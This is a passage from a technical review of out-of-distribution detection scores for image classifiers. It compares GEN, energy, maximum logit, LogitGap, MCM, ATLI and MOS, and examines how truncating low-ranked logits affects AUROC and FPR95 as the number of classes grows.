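They then computed the energy score from only the M largest logits, for twelve values of M between 1 and 1,000. Again, AUROC fell and FPR95 rose on most classifiers as M grew, with ViT as the exception. They plotted these results without listing the values, but they did tabulate results for the two endpoints, which are the maximum logit (M = 1) and the ordinary energy score (M = 1,000).

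| Classifier | AUROC, M = 1 | AUROC, M = 1,000 | FPR95, M = 1 | FPR95, M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50-D | 75.47 | 71.25 | 69.28 | 78.01 |
| DeiT | 76.77 | 72.81 | 64.37 | 69.88 |
| RepVGG | 77.47 | 76.29 | 73.55 | 79.11 |
| BiT | 78.44 | 77.44 | 80.19 | 81.80 |
| Swin | 88.42 | 87.81 | 35.34 | 34.96 |
| ViT | 94.56 | 94.89 | 24.34 | 22.54 |

The AUROC results at these end points support leaving out most of the logits on every classifier except ViT, but they do not show that an intermediate M is better than the top logit alone.

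Swin has a slightly lower FPR95 when the score uses all the logits. The whole improvement comes from ImageNet-O, where FPR95 drops from 52.10% to 45.85%, while it rises on the other three sets. All six classifiers have a lower FPR95 on ImageNet-O with the full energy score than with the maximum logit. This is probably because ImageNet-O consists of images that a ResNet-50 confidently misclassified, so their top logits may be misleadingly high and the other logits more useful. However, the set is small and partly contaminated.

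On ViT, the full energy score beats the maximum logit on all four OOD sets in both measures, though the AUROC differences are small, between 0.1 and 0.6 points.

When a lower-ranked class, such as the 50th, becomes more probable, the truncated energy score rises and the image looks more in-distribution, whereas GEN usually falls and the image looks less so. GEN should therefore do well on classifiers that give OOD images higher logits outside the top class, where those logits make the energy score worse at detecting OOD images.

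The results fit this expectation. On DeiT and ResNet-50-D, where including all logits lowered the energy score's performance by about four points, GEN was more than seven points better than the maximum logit. On ViT, the only classifier where including all logits helped, GEN was slightly worse than the maximum logit.

### How much comes from γ, from M and from tuning

Liu, Lochman and Zach varied M only at γ = 0.1 and γ only at M = 100, so their experiments do not cleanly separate the effects of M and γ. Negative Shannon entropy gives a rough indication of how much each contributes. It averaged 83.09%, 1.54 points above MSP and 2.65 points below GEN. They define it over the same M most probable classes. If they also computed it that way, the 2.65-point gap comes from replacing the Shannon formula with the generalized one, not from truncation. Lower values of γ also gave better results on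 average. Truncation then matters mainly because it makes low values of γ usable.

One experiment tests temperature scaling, a softer form of truncation. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 spreads them out and shrinks the tail's share of the energy score. The results are labelled as an average over six classifiers, but the values at temperature 1 exactly match Swin's, so all of them are probably for Swin alone.

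| Temperature | Energy | GEN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88.48 / 35.03 | 89.53 / 38.94 |
| 0.5 | 88.70 / 33.82 | 90.82 / 34.74 |
| 1 | 87.81 / 34.96 | 91.46 / 32.27 |
| 2 | 62.34 / 61.23 | 87.24 / 61.46 |
| 5 | 62.43 / 61.67 | 84.23 / 69.88 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the energy score was better than both the maximum logit and the ordinary energy score on AUROC and FPR95. Reducing the influence of the lower logits therefore worked better here than removing it completely, as the maximum logit does, but by only 0.3 points of AUROC. At a temperature of 2, which gives the lower logits more weight, AUROC fell to 62%.

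GEN's AUROC was much more stable, but its FPR95 nearly doubled between temperatures of 1 and 2. Developers often rescale logits with a temperature to make a classifier's probabilities more accurate. Someone who receives only the final probabilities may not know about the rescaling, and γ = 0.1 may no longer suit those probabilities.

Liu, Lochman and Zach examined M and γ on the same OOD sets that they used for the main comparison, which they acknowledge is unsuitable for real applications, where the OOD data are unknown. As a check, they kept both values fixed and tested GEN on SUN and Places, after removing the classes that overlap with ImageNet-1k.

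| Score | Four main sets | SUN and Places |
|---|---|---|
| GEN | 85.74 / 54.53 | 83.89 / 63.66 |
| MSP | 81.55 / 61.51 | 83.08 / 66.93 |
| Maximum logit | 81.85 / 57.85 | 80.67 / 64.86 |
| Energy | 80.08 / 61.05 | 78.11 / 67.93 |

GEN still came first, but its AUROC lead over MSP shrank from 4.19 points to 0.81, while its lead over energy stayed almost the same (5.66 and 5.78 points). If the first lead had shrunk because M and γ were fitted to the four main sets, the second should have shrunk too. More likely, SUN and Places suit MSP better than the other sets do. Places also contains many ImageNet-1k objects, which makes small differences there hard to interpret.

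A later experiment suggests how much such tuning can inflate a result. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tuned a single constant in a different score, which uses distances between features and class averages. Over 11 ImageNet-1k classifiers, AUROC was 0.52 points higher on average when they chose the constant on half of the OOD set they then tested on than when they chose it only on the other OOD sets. GEN has two constants, but Liu, Lochman and Zach used the same pair for every classifier and OOD set, which leaves less room for overfitting. Tuning is therefore unlikely to account for most of a four-point lead.

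### Later replications

Two later comparisons, both by researchers proposing competing methods, found a similar advantage for GEN. The table shows average AUROC and FPR95.

| Comparison | Classifiers | OOD sets | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Lochman and Zach | 6 | 4 | 81.55 / 61.51 | 81.85 / 57.85 | 80.08 / 61.05 | 85.74 / 54.53 |
| Shijo and colleagues | 6 | 6 | 82.12 / 58.30 | 81.89 / 54.51 | 80.66 / 56.40 | 85.33 / 50.45 |
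| Lee and Kang | 11 | 5 | 82.01 / 61.47 | 80.83 / 58.52 | 75.81 / 63.38 | 86.01 / 53.14 |

The comparison by Shijo and colleagues is the closer replication, because they describe GEN as using the top 10% of the probabilities, as in the original. Most of their classifiers were different, although their Swin has the same accuracy as the 2023 Swin and may be the same model. GEN beat MSP in both measures on all six classifiers.

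The ViT exception did not recur when Shijo and colleagues tested a larger vision transformer with 304 million parameters. On that model, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 83.21%, energy 81.38% and GEN 88.92%. The exception was instead MobileNetV3, the small convolutional network, on which energy reached 83.61%, the maximum logit 83.17% and GEN only 81.91%. In each of the two studies, exactly one classifier did better with energy than with the maximum logit, and it was also the only one on which GEN did worse than the maximum logit. This supports the explanation that GEN's advantage depends on the direction in which the lower-ranked classes differ between ID and OOD images.

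Shijo and colleagues also tested TRIM, a 2024 method that uses a fixed band of about ten probabilities just below the top few. It averaged 77.21% AUROC and 63.46% FPR95, worse than MSP, so removing the tail is evidently not enough if the score also leaves out the top class.

Lee and Kang deliberately gave GEN an advantage by choosing γ separately for each classifier on the test sets. They do not report the value of M. GEN's lead over MSP was larger on the easier far-OOD sets (90.09% against 85.24%) than on NINCO and SSB-hard (79.89% against 77.17%). On those two harder sets, GEN still accepted 69% of OOD images at the 95% threshold.

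GEN's advantage over energy can be much smaller on a single classifier. Guglielmo and Masana measured 84.60% for GEN and 84.03% for energy with a standard ResNet-50, whereas the gap reported in 2023 on ResNet-50-D was 11.5 points.

Training may explain part of the difference. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors, tuned on separate validation data, across eight OOD sets and 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how they were trained. Modern training recipes that raise accuracy above the original ResNet-50's 76.19% tended to make OOD detection worse. Detection worsened sharply for some methods that modify activations, but GEN's AUROC hardly fell.

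GEN's AUROC dropped steeply on the less accurate models, most of which had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand deliberately manipulated images. Krumpl and colleagues found that this training shrinks the gaps between logits. No detector was best for all 56 models.

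## Choosing how many logits to keep

The best number of logits to keep, M, depends on the OOD inputs, which are unknown when M is chosen. GEN's developers chose M = 100 by trying values on their own OOD test sets. Liang and colleagues propose two ways to set M for their LogitGap score without real OOD images.

### The LogitGap score

LogitGap is the largest logit minus the mean of the logits ranked 2 to M. With the logits in descending order:

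LogitGap = f₁ − (f₂ + … + f_M)/(M − 1)

In an invented example with six classes, an ID input has logits (10, 4, 3, 1, 0, 0) and an OOD input has (7, 5, 4, 1, 0, 0).

| M | ID score | OOD score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

The two inputs' top logits differ by 3. At M = 3, the next two logits add 1 to the difference because they are higher for the OOD input. The last three logits are the same for both inputs, so including them reduces that contribution from 1 to 0.4.

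Higher logits in the tail lower LogitGap and MSP but raise the energy score. Unlike the other two scores, LogitGap has no exponentials, so every logit in its average counts equally, however small. With 1,000 classes and no truncation, the 900 lowest logits have about 90% of the weight in that average.

In Liang and colleagues' results for CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model, the top logit averaged 30.8 for ImageNet-1k images and 26.5 for iNaturalist images, while the other logits averaged 17.3 and 17.9. The top logit therefore accounts for 4.3 of the 4.9 points by which the untruncated scores differ, and the lower logits for the other 0.6. The lower logits matter more for Textures, where they account for 1.6 of 3.7 points.

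### A fixed share or a search

The simpler rule sets M to 20% of the classes, so M is 200 for ImageNet-1k and 20 for ImageNet-100, which contains 100 randomly chosen ImageNet-1k classes. For tasks with only 10 or 20 classes, Liang and colleagues use 50%.

The alternative is a search that needs no more than 100 ID images:

1. Compute the feature vectors of the ID images.
2. Mix random pairs of vectors from different classes, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and add random noise. This gives an equal number of imitation OOD samples.
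3. Compute the logits of both groups and, for each possible M, average the logits ranked 2 to M.
4. Choose the M for which this average is highest in the imitation OOD group relative to the ID group.

The last step follows from maximizing the difference between the mean ID score and the mean OOD score. If A_M is the average of the logits ranked 2 to M, this difference is

(mean f₁ for ID − mean f₁ for OOD) + (mean A_M for OOD − mean A_M for ID).

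The top logits do not depend on M, so the search only has to maximize the part that contains A_M. In the six-class example, that part is 1.0 at M = 2 and M = 3 and falls to 0.4 at M = 6. Adding a rank helps only if the two groups differ more at that rank than they do on average at the ranks already included.

This criterion compares only the mean scores, not their spread. Suppose M = 50 gives a mean difference of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 3.0 in each group, while M = 200 gives a mean difference of 3.6 with a standard deviation of 2.0. If the scores follow normal distributions, AUROC is 83% at M = 50 and 90% at M = 200, but the search picks M = 50 because its mean difference is larger.

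Even with the right OOD images, the search can miss the best M, but in practice this seems to raise the false positive rate only slightly. When Liang and colleagues ran the search for ImageNet-1k with real NINCO images in place of the imitation samples, it chose M = 100, which gave an FPR95 of 77.22%. Trying values across the whole range gave a best FPR95 of 76.40%, at M = 395, which is less than one point lower.

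Using the imitation samples instead of real OOD images changed FPR95 even less, by at most 0.35 points. They led to M = 88, compared with 90 to 110 for real images from three OOD sets. This is surprising, because the samples may not resemble real OOD images at all. The noise has a weight of 0.8 in each of the 512 entries of a CLIP ViT-B/16 feature vector, which gives it a length of about 18. If the image features have length one, as they do when CLIP compares them with text, the samples are almost pure noise. Someone also still has to set the mixing weights and the noise strength by hand, and Liang and colleagues used no noise for the 10-class and 20-class tasks.

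### Results with CLIP

CLIP can classify images without training on the ID classes. The logit for each class is the cosine similarity between the image's feature vector and the feature vector of a text such as "this is a photo of a dog". Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives typical values of about 0.3 for matching image-text pairs and 0.1 for other pairs. The averages of 30.8 and 17.3 above appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

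The usual baseline for CLIP is maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. MCM divides CLIP's similarities by a temperature and then computes MSP from them.

Liang and colleagues compared the scores on NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD, a set of 31,807 manually checked images from 637 other ImageNet classes. The table gives averages over the three sets for CLIP ViT-B/16.

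| Score | ImageNet-1k FPR95 | ImageNet-1k AUROC | ImageNet-100 FPR95 | ImageNet-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.61 | 74.80 | 52.46 | 89.14 |
| MCM | 78.83 | 77.15 | 49.94 | 90.35 |
| Maximum logit | 77.47 | 76.96 | 46.68 | 90.10 |
| LogitGap, fixed M | 75.18 | 79.23 | 44.16 | 91.44 |
| LogitGap, searched M | 74.92 | 79.41 | 44.16 | 91.44 |

The search improved FPR95 by only 0.26 points on ImageNet-1k. On ImageNet-100 it chose M = 20, the same value as the fixed rule. It helped more on three easier OOD sets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O), where average FPR95 was 43.67% for MCM, 43.41% with fixed M and 41.09% with searched M.

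The advantage is smaller for a conventional classifier. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k and tested on five OOD sets, LogitGap had an average FPR95 of 47.60%, compared with 49.06% for MSP, and the two had almost the same AUROC (84.65% and 84.62%).

### Comparison with the untruncated score

Liang and colleagues do not include LogitGap without truncation in their main results, but an appendix gives FPR95 for values of M up to 995 with 1,000 classes and up to 99 with 100 classes. The next table shows those results averaged over the same three OOD sets.

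| Logits kept | ImageNet-1k FPR95 | ImageNet-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% (95 or 9) | 74.9 | 46.3 |
| About 20% (195 or 19) | 75.2 | 44.2 |
| About 50% (495 or 49) | 76.2 | 45.2 |
| About 80% (795 or 79) | 77.6 | 48.2 |
| Nearly all (995 or 99) | 78.9 | 50.3 |
| MCM, for comparison | 78.8 | 49.9 |

LogitGap performs no better than MCM when it keeps nearly all the logits, so its whole advantage in these tests comes from truncation. The tests show no benefit from avoiding the softmax, although Liang and colleagues argue that this also helps LogitGap because the softmax discards information about the size of the logits.

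De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* why the two scores agree. If the temperature T is large compared with the range of the logits,

MCM ≈ 1/C + (f₁ − mean of all logits)/(C × T).

The difference in brackets is the untruncated LogitGap multiplied by (C − 1)/C, so MCM and untruncated LogitGap rank inputs in nearly the same order. Cosine similarities span such a narrow range that a temperature of 1 is high enough for the approximation to be accurate. For one class at 0.3 and 999 at 0.1, MCM is 0.00122 and the approximation gives 0.00120. In the paper's experiments, replacing MCM with the difference in brackets changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points.

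An experiment with sound recordings seems to contradict this. Liang and colleagues used CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, with 25 ID and 25 OOD sound classes. FPR95 was 26.40% for MCM, 27.90% for MCM restricted to the top five classes and 17.50% for LogitGap with M = 5. At a high temperature, the two truncated scores should rank inputs almost identically. The softmax in this test was probably much sharper, in which case scoring the logits without it can change the ranking.

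Liang and colleagues describe performance as stable when M is between 20% and 50% of the classes, a range over which average FPR95 changes by about one point on both ID datasets. For ImageNet-1k, the value found by search, 88, is below this range and performs slightly better. The best M also depends on the OOD set. Among the values tested with ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset, the best was 395 for NINCO and 95 for ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD.

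Keeping too few logits is worse than keeping all of them. At M = 5, average FPR95 on ImageNet-1k rises to 82.5%, compared with 77.5% for the maximum logit alone. This is probably because closely related classes, such as dog breeds, often have logits close to the maximum, and subtracting only those makes an ordinary ID photograph look unfamiliar.

### The theorem about LogitGap and MCM

Liang and colleagues also present a theorem that LogitGap's false positive rate is never higher than MCM's if the softmax temperature exceeds 2(C − 1), which is 1,998 for 1,000 classes. Ming and colleagues use a temperature of 1 in most of their experiments and report similar results at 10, so the theorem does not apply to MCM as people use it. It also covers only the untruncated LogitGap, so it gives no reason to prefer a smaller M.

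At temperatures that high, the two scores rank inputs almost identically, so neither can do much better than the other. LogitGap can even do slightly worse, contrary to the theorem. This happens, for example, with three classes and a temperature of 5, which is above the required 4, if every ID input has similarities (0.4, 0, 0) and every OOD input has (0.41, 0.4, −0.4).

| Input | LogitGap, M = 3 | MCM, temperature 5 |
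|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.40 | 0.3513 |
| OOD | 0.41 | 0.3511 |

With thresholds that just accept the ID inputs, LogitGap accepts all the OOD inputs and MCM rejects them all.

The error is in the last step of the proof. If λ is MCM's decision threshold, the argument needs a temperature of at least

2(C − 1) × λ/(λ − 1/C),

but the theorem keeps only the factor 2(C − 1). At high temperatures λ is barely above 1/C, so the omitted factor is enormous. For example, take 1,000 classes, a temperature of 2,000 and a threshold that accepts images whose top similarity is at least 0.1 above the mean. The argument then needs a temperature of about 40 million. Raising the temperature moves λ even closer to 1/C and pushes the requirement up further, so no temperature satisfies it.

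Ming and colleagues' own theorem has a much weaker requirement. It gives conditions under which MCM's false positive rate is no higher than that of the maximum similarity without a softmax. For ImageNet-100 and iNaturalist, they estimated that the temperature had to exceed about 0.65, and they usually set it to 1.

### Results on other ID datasets

De la Jara and colleagues tested LogitGap with CLIP ViT-B/16 on a wider range of ID datasets, including CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The table gives FPR95.

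| ID dataset | Maximum logit | MCM | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 72.7 | 60.0 | 59.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | 45.7 | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 26.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.5 | 82.4 | 88.0 |
| MNIST | 23.5 | 30.8 | 50.7 |

Since MCM is nearly the same as the untruncated LogitGap here, comparing the last two columns shows the effect of truncation. Truncation helped on the two ImageNet datasets and hurt on the other three. A variant that always averages 20% of the logits below the top one did even worse on the two ten-class datasets, with 34.6% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on MNIST. The number of classes cannot be the only reason, because CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 both have 100 classes, yet truncation hurt on the first and worked well on the second. The MNIST result is weaker evidence, because CLIP classified only 38% of the digits correctly.

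The maximum logit was best on the three datasets where truncation hurt. De la Jara and colleagues attribute such reversals to two kinds of evidence, which are how strongly an image matches its best class and how far that class stands out from the others. LogitGap and MCM measure only the second. On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, the maximum logit had an FPR95 of 2% and MCM had 23%. Changing M cannot recover the strength of the match, because subtracting any average of logits cancels a shift that all the logits share.

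The same researchers propose a remedy that keeps both kinds of evidence. They rank an image against ID images on the original score and on a separate measure of each kind of evidence, then use the lowest of the three percentile ranks. This reduced LogitGap's FPR95 from 50.7% to 31.3%, averaged with equal weight across the ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST groups. MCM's fell to 30.5%, so truncation no longer gave an advantage on average.

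### Selecting individual ranks

LogitGap keeps consecutive ranks from the top, whereas ATLI, by Shijo and colleagues, can skip ranks. For each rank below the first, ATLI uses AUROC minus FPR95 to measure how well the logit separates training images from artificial OOD examples. It keeps the best 10% of ranks and adds their standardized logits to the top logit, each with the sign that suits the classifier.

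Both measures depend on the spread of the logits as well as their means, so this selection avoids the main weakness of LogitGap's search. But it scores each rank separately, without considering how the selected logits vary together, so it can select two ranks that carry nearly the same information.

Across six ImageNet-1k classifiers and six OOD sets, ATLI averaged 86.86% AUROC and 47.78% FPR95, which is 1.5 and 2.7 points better than GEN. Shijo and colleagues also tested a fixed band, ranks 10 to 80, on every classifier. The individual results for this band average 85.86% AUROC and 51.03% FPR95, although the paper reports averages of 86.75% and 50.20%. Most of the AUROC gain from selecting ranks separately for each classifier comes from Eva, where AUROC rose from 87.25% to 92.28%. On MobileNetV3, separate selection worsened FPR95 from 60.84% to 65.40%. The comparison somewhat favors the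 fixed band, because the researchers chose it after seeing results on iNaturalist, one of the test sets.

ATLI needs few training images. With 1,000 instead of 100,000, its average AUROC was 86.93% and its average FPR95 was 48.09%. It depends much more on the artificial OOD examples. When these consisted only of unlikely feature vectors, AUROC on ResNet-50d fell to 51.43%, close to chance, compared with 78.89% for blended images alone and 78.68% for both together. Poor examples can lower AUROC this much because they determine the sign of each logit as well as the choice of ranks, whereas in LogitGap's search they affect only M.

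The choice of ranks can also matter during training. *RankOOD* (2025) trains classifiers to reproduce a ranking of the classes and compares different subsets of ranks on CIFAR-100. AUROC was unstable with only a few ranks from the top or the bottom. Combining top and bottom ranks worked better, but adding too many made detection worse.

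## What happens as the number of classes grows

Liu, Lochman and Zach write that the smallest logits "seem to introduce noise", which "might be especially detrimental" in fine-grained tasks with many classes. Their experiments support the first claim for most of the classifiers they tested. But those classifiers all have 1,000 classes, so the results cannot show whether the damage grows with the number of classes. Liu, Lochman and Zach cite only their synthetic tests as evidence that it does. Liang and colleagues similarly argue that as the number of classes grows, a larger share of them are unrelated to a given image.

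### Class count, similarity and the network

Datasets with more classes often also have classes that are more alike, and researchers tend to use larger networks for them. Similarity alone can have a much bigger effect than the number of classes. In this invented example, every class that matches the image has a logit of 6 and every unrelated class has a logit of 0.

| Classes | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
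| 1 matching, 9 unrelated | 0.978 | 6.02 |
| 1 matching, 18 unrelated | 0.957 | 6.04 |
| 10 matching, 9 unrelated | 0.100 | 8.30 |

The last two rows both have 19 classes. Adding nine unrelated classes hardly changes either score, but adding nine near-duplicates of the correct class cuts MSP to about a tenth and raises the energy score by 2.3.

In *MOS*, Huang and Li trained a ResNetv2-101 on random subsets of 50 to 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes, with 700 images per class. The average FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. The classes also became more similar as their number grew, because ImageNet-1k has about 120 dog breeds and a random 50 classes include only about six. The experiment shows that detection gets harder, but it has no truncated score to compare with MSP, so it doesn't show that the tail is the cause.

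Part of the difficulty is that an OOD image's largest logit tends to grow with the number of classes. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the maximum logit for large label sets on the grounds that logits, unlike probabilities, are not normalized and so do not depend on the number of classes. That may be true of individual logits, but if an OOD image's logits were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest would average 1.5 with ten classes, 3.2 with 1,000 and about 4.0 with 20,000. With more classes, an unfamiliar image has more chances to resemble one of them, and top-M truncation always keeps the class it resembles most.

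The maximum logit can still be the better choice on large label sets. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports an average AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 90.22% for the maximum logit and 90.08% for MSP, but in its large-scale tests the gap exceeds ten points on some OOD sets. Those tests also used different images, so the class count may not be the only cause.

### Four benchmarks compared

Guglielmo and Masana report results for GEN and the energy score on four ID datasets from OpenOOD, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. One of them, ImageNet-200, is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k. The table shows how much better GEN was than energy. The last column compares the maximum logit with energy on the near-OOD sets, using Zhang and colleagues' results.

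| ID dataset | Classes | Network | GEN: AUROC gain | GEN: FPR95 reduction | Maximum logit: near-OOD AUROC gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 7.20 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ResNet-18 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | ResNet-18 | 0.78 | 3.67 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | ResNet-50 | 0.57 | 2.97 | 0.57 |

GEN's advantage does not grow steadily with the number of classes. On the two CIFAR datasets, it is smaller with 100 classes than with ten, although the architecture is the same and the OOD sets are nearly the same. On the two ImageNet datasets, it is smaller with 1,000 classes than with 200. The OOD sets are the same there, but the network is different. The gains in AUROC are larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR, but the two pairs of datasets also differ in image size and OOD data.

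GEN and energy also use different formulas, so these gains do not isolate the effect of truncation. If GEN used its original setting of M = 100, it would keep every class on both CIFAR datasets, and truncation would not contribute to the largest reduction in FPR95, which is on CIFAR-10.

The maximum logit is a cleaner comparison because it differs from the energy score only by the tail term. On near-OOD images, its advantage over energy rose with each step in the number of classes, from −0.06 to 0.57 points. This is the best support in these results for the idea that the tail does more harm when there are more classes, but the effect is small and does not extend to far-OOD images, where the advantage fell from 0.25 points with 200 classes to 0.10 with 1,000. Averaged over all five OOD sets, the advantage was 0.3 points with either number of classes.

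A harder version of the two ImageNet benchmarks adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the ID classes to the ID test data. In Guglielmo and Masana's results for this version, going from 200 to 1,000 classes again made almost no difference to the leads that GEN and the maximum logit had over energy. GEN's AUROC was 0.95 points higher than energy's with 200 classes and 1.05 points higher with 1,000. The maximum logit's was 0.71 points higher than energy's with 200 classes and 0.67 points higher with 1,000.

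### One network with four label lists

CLIP's classes are just a list of texts, so researchers can change the number of classes without changing the network. Liang and colleagues tested the same CLIP ViT-B/16 with 10, 20, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes. MCM ranks images almost exactly as the untruncated LogitGap does, so the difference between MCM and the truncated LogitGap is a good estimate of the effect of truncation. The table gives AUROC and FPR95.

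| Classes | Logits kept | MCM | LogitGap | AUROC gain | FPR95 reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 98.88 / 6.40 | 99.05 / 3.80 | 0.17 | 2.60 |
| 20 | 10 | 97.17 / 22.60 | 98.14 / 14.00 | 0.97 | 8.60 |
| 100 | 20 | 90.35 / 49.94 | 91.44 / 44.16 | 1.09 | 5.78 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 77.15 / 78.83 | 79.23 / 75.18 | 2.08 | 3.65 |

The gain in AUROC grows with the number of classes, as the noise argument predicts, but the reduction in FPR95 is largest with 20 classes and then shrinks. The AUROC gain also grows partly because MCM has more room for improvement when there are more classes. MCM is 1.1 points short of a perfect AUROC with ten classes and 22.9 points short with 1,000. Truncation closes 15% of that shortfall with ten classes, 34% with 20, 11% with 100 and 9% with 1,000.

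Replacing the energy score with the maximum logit on the same model gives a similar pattern. As the number of classes grows from 100 to 1,000, the AUROC gain rises from 1.0 to 2.2 points, while the FPR95 reduction falls from 5.8 to 4.1 points.

This comparison is weakened by differences other than the number of classes. The two longer lists were tested with the same OOD images, but the two shorter ones each used the other's images as OOD data. The share of logits kept also varied, and the longer lists contain more closely related classes. Still, truncation clearly helped with as few as 20 classes, so its benefit does not depend on a tail of hundreds of classes.

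### Beyond 1,000 classes

The truncation experiments by Liu, Lochman and Zach, by Liang and colleagues, and by Shijo and colleagues all use at most 1,000 classes. Other work uses more classes, but the examples below do not isolate the effect of discarding low-ranked logits.

*Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) trains a vision transformer on ImageNet-21k, which has more than 12.8 million training images and 21,843 classes, but evaluates it on only the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. This removes the same classes for every image, whereas top-M truncation selects classes separately for each image. The paper's OOD images come from ImageNet-C, which consists of corrupted pictures of the ID classes, so they are not OOD under the definition by Bitterwolf and colleagues.

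Long lists of classes are also used for other purposes. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* adds many labels to CLIP's list, chosen to be unlike the ID classes. A strong match with one of them is evidence that an image is OOD, so the extra labels add information rather than noise. Language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, and Tang and colleagues truncate their logits to generate better text, not to detect unfamiliar inputs.

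Any claim about how truncation affects classifiers with tens of thousands of classes is therefore an extrapolation. In the earlier calculation with normally distributed small logits and 1,000 classes, the tail outweighed the top logit in the energy score whenever the top logit was below 7.4. With 21,843 classes, that limit would be 10.5. It is unknown whether real tails become noisier in proportion, and the extra logits may do little harm if they vary independently.

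### Keeping 100 classes or keeping 10%

GEN's setting for ImageNet-1k can be read as either "keep 100 classes" or "keep 10% of the classes". The two rules agree at 1,000 classes but can differ widely at other class counts.

| Classes | Keep 100 | Keep 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (all) | 1 |
| 100 | 100 (all) | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 21,843 | 100 | 2,184 |

With ten classes, the first rule removes nothing. The second rule keeps only the top class, so GEN ranks images exactly as MSP does as long as each image's top probability is above 50%.

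Keeping a fixed number of classes makes sense if an image resembles the same number of classes as the list grows. For example, adding vehicles and furniture to an animal classifier would not increase the number of classes that resemble a photograph of a dog. Keeping a fixed share makes sense if the new classes subdivide the old ones. If every class were split into 22 finer ones, an image that used to resemble 100 classes would resemble about 2,200. Real label lists grow in both ways, and unevenly, so the right number to keep can differ between a dog and a teapot in the same classifier.

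How much it hurts to keep too many classes depends on how noisy they are. Suppose again that the small logits follow a standard normal distribution. With 1,000 classes, the 100 largest together contribute as much to the energy score as a single logit of about 6.5. With 21,843 classes, the 100 largest contribute as much as a logit of 7.6, and the 2,184 largest as much as one of 9.5. So even with a fixed M, somewhat more noise enters the score as the number of classes grows, because the 100 largest values in a bigger random sample are higher.

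Liang and colleagues' results fall between keeping a constant number of logits and keeping a constant share. Their search gave M = 20 for 100 classes and M = 88 for 1,000, so the number of logits rose about 4.4 times when the number of classes rose tenfold. If this relationship continued, 21,843 classes would need an M of about 640, though two values from one CLIP model are very little to extrapolate from. Their fixed rule also keeps a smaller share of the logits when there are more classes.

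### Why fine-grained classes may need a larger M

When M is very small, the score compares the top class only with its close relatives. This problem is worse in a fine-grained label set, such as a list of bird species, because the top class has more close relatives.

In an invented example, a photograph of a gull has a logit of 10 for the correct species, 9 for each related species and 2 for every other class. An OOD image has a top logit of 8 and a logit of 4 for every other class, so its LogitGap is 4 for any M. If the classes include at least four relatives of the gull, the gull's LogitGap at M = 5 is only 1, and the detector ranks the OOD image as more familiar. The gull scores higher than the OOD image only when M is large enough to include enough unrelated classes, which requires M to be at least 9 with four relatives and at least 35 with 19.

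Fine-grained classes therefore favor a larger M, while noise favors a smaller one. A list of 1,000 bird species may need a larger M than a list of 1,000 varied objects. M = 100 is too small to cover all the dog breeds in ImageNet-1k.

Another option is to score by the maximum logit, which ignores related classes and worked much better than MCM in De la Jara and colleagues' test on bird species.

### Grouping the classes before scoring

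*MOS* handles long label lists by dividing the classes into fixed groups and applying a separate softmax to each group, rather than discarding low-ranked classes for each image. For ImageNet-1k, Huang and Li used eight groups from the dataset's taxonomy, including animals, artifacts and plants.

Each group gets an extra class called "others". For a training image of a dog, the correct answer is the dog's breed in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven groups. Every training image thus gives seven groups an example of something unfamiliar, without any real OOD data. The training loss is the sum of the groups' usual losses.

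The Minimum Others Score, which gives the method its name, is the lowest probability of "others" across all groups, with the sign reversed so that ID images score higher. An ID image should have a low probability of "others" in its own group, while an OOD image should have a high one in every group. Here is an invented example with two groups of two classes each.

| Image | Animal logits (dog, cat, others) | Artifact logits (car, chair, others) | "Others" probabilities | Score |
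|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (ID) | 6, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 5 | 0.006 and 0.976 | −0.006 |
| Unfamiliar object | 2, 1, 4 | 2, 2, 4 | 0.844 and 0.787 | −0.787 |

If the car and chair logits for the dog image rise by 1, the probability of "others" in the artifact group falls to 0.936, but the score stays the same. Grouping thus protects the score from variation in unrelated groups, much as truncation does. Every class in a group still affects that group's "others" probability, and the eight ImageNet-1k groups average 125 classes each.

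Unlike the truncation methods, MOS needs further training. Huang and Li retrained the last layer of a BiT network and compared MOS with other scores on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. One of these, KL matching, compares an image's probabilities with a typical set of probabilities for each class.

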